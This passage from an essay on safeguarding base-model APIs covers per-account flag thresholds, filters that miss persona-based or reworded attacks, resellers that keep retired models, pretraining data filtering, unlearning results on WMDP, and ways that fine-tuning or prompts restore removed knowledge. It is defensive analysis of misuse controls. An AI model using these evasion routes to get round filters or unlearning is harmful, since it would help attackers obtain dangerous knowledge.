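The provider can do much better by counting flags per account. If it suspends an account at the third flag, the attacker has a 14 per cent chance of receiving a harmful answer before the suspension. But honest customers get flagged too. One who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day has an 8 per cent chance each day of getting at least three false flags. If the provider waits for ten flags, it will almost never suspend this honest customer by mistake, but the attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer first rises to 40 per cent. A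 sensible compromise is to slow the account down at the third flag and have a person review it.

In practice, the filter's mistakes also tend to come in clusters. A toxicology laboratory may set off the filter fifty times a day, and an attacker who finds a wording that the filter misses can reuse it without being flagged. The reviewer therefore needs to see the account's declared use and some of its unflagged traffic as well as the flagged texts. The provider can supply this traffic only if it keeps prompts and outputs for a while.

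Some evidence supports checking several requests together. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested a biology filter on 90 attacks spread over several turns. The filter had detected 51 per cent of them after the first turn and 98 per cent after the third. When the attacks relied on an invented persona, it had detected 3 per cent after the first turn and 90 per cent after the second. A completions endpoint has no turns, and each call arrives as a separate piece of text, so the provider has to link the calls by account.

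Repeated sampling produces a distinctive pattern of hundreds of calls that share one prompt. Researchers who test base models produce the same pattern, so it can justify a closer look but is not evidence of bad intent.

If a review confirms misuse, the provider can close the account. It can also withdraw the model for all its users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but other companies may still offer it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how providers disclose changes, describes two models that stayed available elsewhere after their developers had retired them. Anthropic ended access to Claude 3 Haiku through its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September. Cohere's Command R stayed on Bedrock for eleven months after Cohere had retired it. These were routine retirements, and an emergency withdrawal would presumably be faster,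 but a developer that sells its base model through other companies should have a contract that lets it stop those sales the same day.

Filters can also differ between sellers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when serving OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not. People who want to misuse a model will tend to choose the seller with the weakest filter.

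### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't recite a fact it has never learned, whatever the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a developer can limit misuse by removing dangerous text before pretraining. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, so the results apply fairly directly to base models.

The filter used a list of terms taken from some 24,000 biology papers. It kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent of the collection. A small classifier could then identify which of the others were about the dangerous subjects. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

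To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from Li and colleagues' WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. A model can get 46 per cent right by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone. In another version of the test, they had the model score each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, or when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

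Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. Removing tokens slightly lowered scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, but not in other fields. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but these results don't show how well they would work on a model a thousand times larger.

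A probe on the larger filtered models distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as a probe on an unfiltered model. So a developer can remove a subject from the training data and still monitor for it.

Filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model but seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text did not consistently protect models, and suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents while toxicity does not. A provider can therefore hope to remove parts of virology this way, but not the ability to write spam or propaganda, which account for most of the detected misuse of GPT-3.

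Developers also mean different things by "filtering". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future work. That filtering would not be meant to limit what the model knows about weapons. Someone judging a release should ask which subjects the developer removed and how much the model's scores on them fell.

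### Unlearning

A developer whose model has already finished pretraining can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a subject. In Li and colleagues' method, the training pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards what it would be for a novice. At the same time it keeps the activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to what it was. These are the results for two chat models, in per cent except for MT-Bench:

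| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (WMDP) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Computer security (WMDP) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Guessing gets 25 per cent on the first three tests, so both models lost nearly all the knowledge that the WMDP questions measure. The larger model lost more of its other abilities, dropping almost four points in general knowledge and half a point in conversation. Li and colleagues left chemistry knowledge in place because they were unsure that the benefit of removing it would outweigh such losses. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the knowledge, using only one question from each subject. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50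 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

Unlearning gives weak protection if the provider also sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for davinci-002. Rathi and Radford found that, in their largest model, undoing their token filter took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing a later version of this method. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained against medical text at intervals during pretraining. Their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone. These differences don't matter when customers can only write prompts, so a provider can get much of the same protection simply by not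 offering fine-tuning.

A related technique confines what the model learns about a subject to a small part of its weights during training, so that the developer can remove that part. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run then yields two models, the complete one for trusted users and the one with the part removed for everybody else, whereas data filtering would require two training runs.

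### Supplying the missing knowledge

Customers can use the prompt to supply knowledge that the developer removed from a model. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that in-context learning makes this possible even if the model never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 biology questions. Their models, trained on filtered data, did well when the prompt included the summary of a paper that contained the answer.

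In an experiment reported in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), five examples from the removed material did not restore a 6-billion-parameter model's knowledge of the rest. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because their prompt contained the answer and the model didn't have to remember it. Five examples of a subject don't contain the answers to other questions about it, and a prompt can't make the model remember facts that are no longer there.

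How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. Someone who already has the right paper gets only help with reading it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a model. Help with reading may still matter a lot to a novice with a hundred pages of technical text.

Circuit-breaking, the training method that disrupts a model's internal processing, made O'Brien and colleagues' models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. No combination of defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and put the dangerous text in its prompt. Such disruption can also hurt honest users. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) describes models that, after ordinary unlearning, failed to use facts in the prompt about a removed subject. One gave the wrong city for a writer's childhood, and another produced a string of nonsense. A provider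 may welcome such failures in virology, but they might also prevent a doctor who pastes in a virology paper from getting a usable summary.

### When to test again

Each of these controls depends on facts that change after launch. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for further action. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as a filter, a tool or the computing budget for each answer, would require the provider to disclose it.

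When a provider replaces the filter on a base model, disclosing the change is not enough. The filter takes the place of refusal training, so replacing it is comparable to retraining a chat model's refusals. The provider should at least rerun its misuse tests with the new filter.

Four other events deserve a new test:

- **A new prompting method.** The provider can keep the tasks from its launch tests and try the method on them within days. It should begin with tasks on which the model came close to succeeding.
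- **A longer context.** Customers can then include more demonstrations, or a whole manual in place of one page. This weakens data filtering and unlearning in particular, and it gives the filters longer texts to judge.
- **New tools.** With a search tool, the software around the model can find the missing paper, so the user no longer needs to know which one to look for. A tool that runs code lets the user discard failed attempts automatically.
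- **A model update.** This includes compressing the weights, changing the tokenizer or starting to sell fine-tuning, as well as new training.

The developer should also run a new test when it finds misuse that the launch tests did not predict. Medical spam written with OpenAI's model, for example, would have been a reason to test what else the model could do for people selling things.

Outsiders often can't tell when a developer has updated a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" within nineteen months. None of the nine developers they studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a call was the one described in the safety report. Six had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read as prohibiting it. One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its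 content, so giving each version a fixed identity is feasible.

If an endpoint returns probabilities for the prompt, a customer can check whether a base model has changed by sending the same few pages every day and comparing the probabilities. Tiny differences can come from the hardware, but a lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed the weights or their compression, and that old test results may no longer apply.
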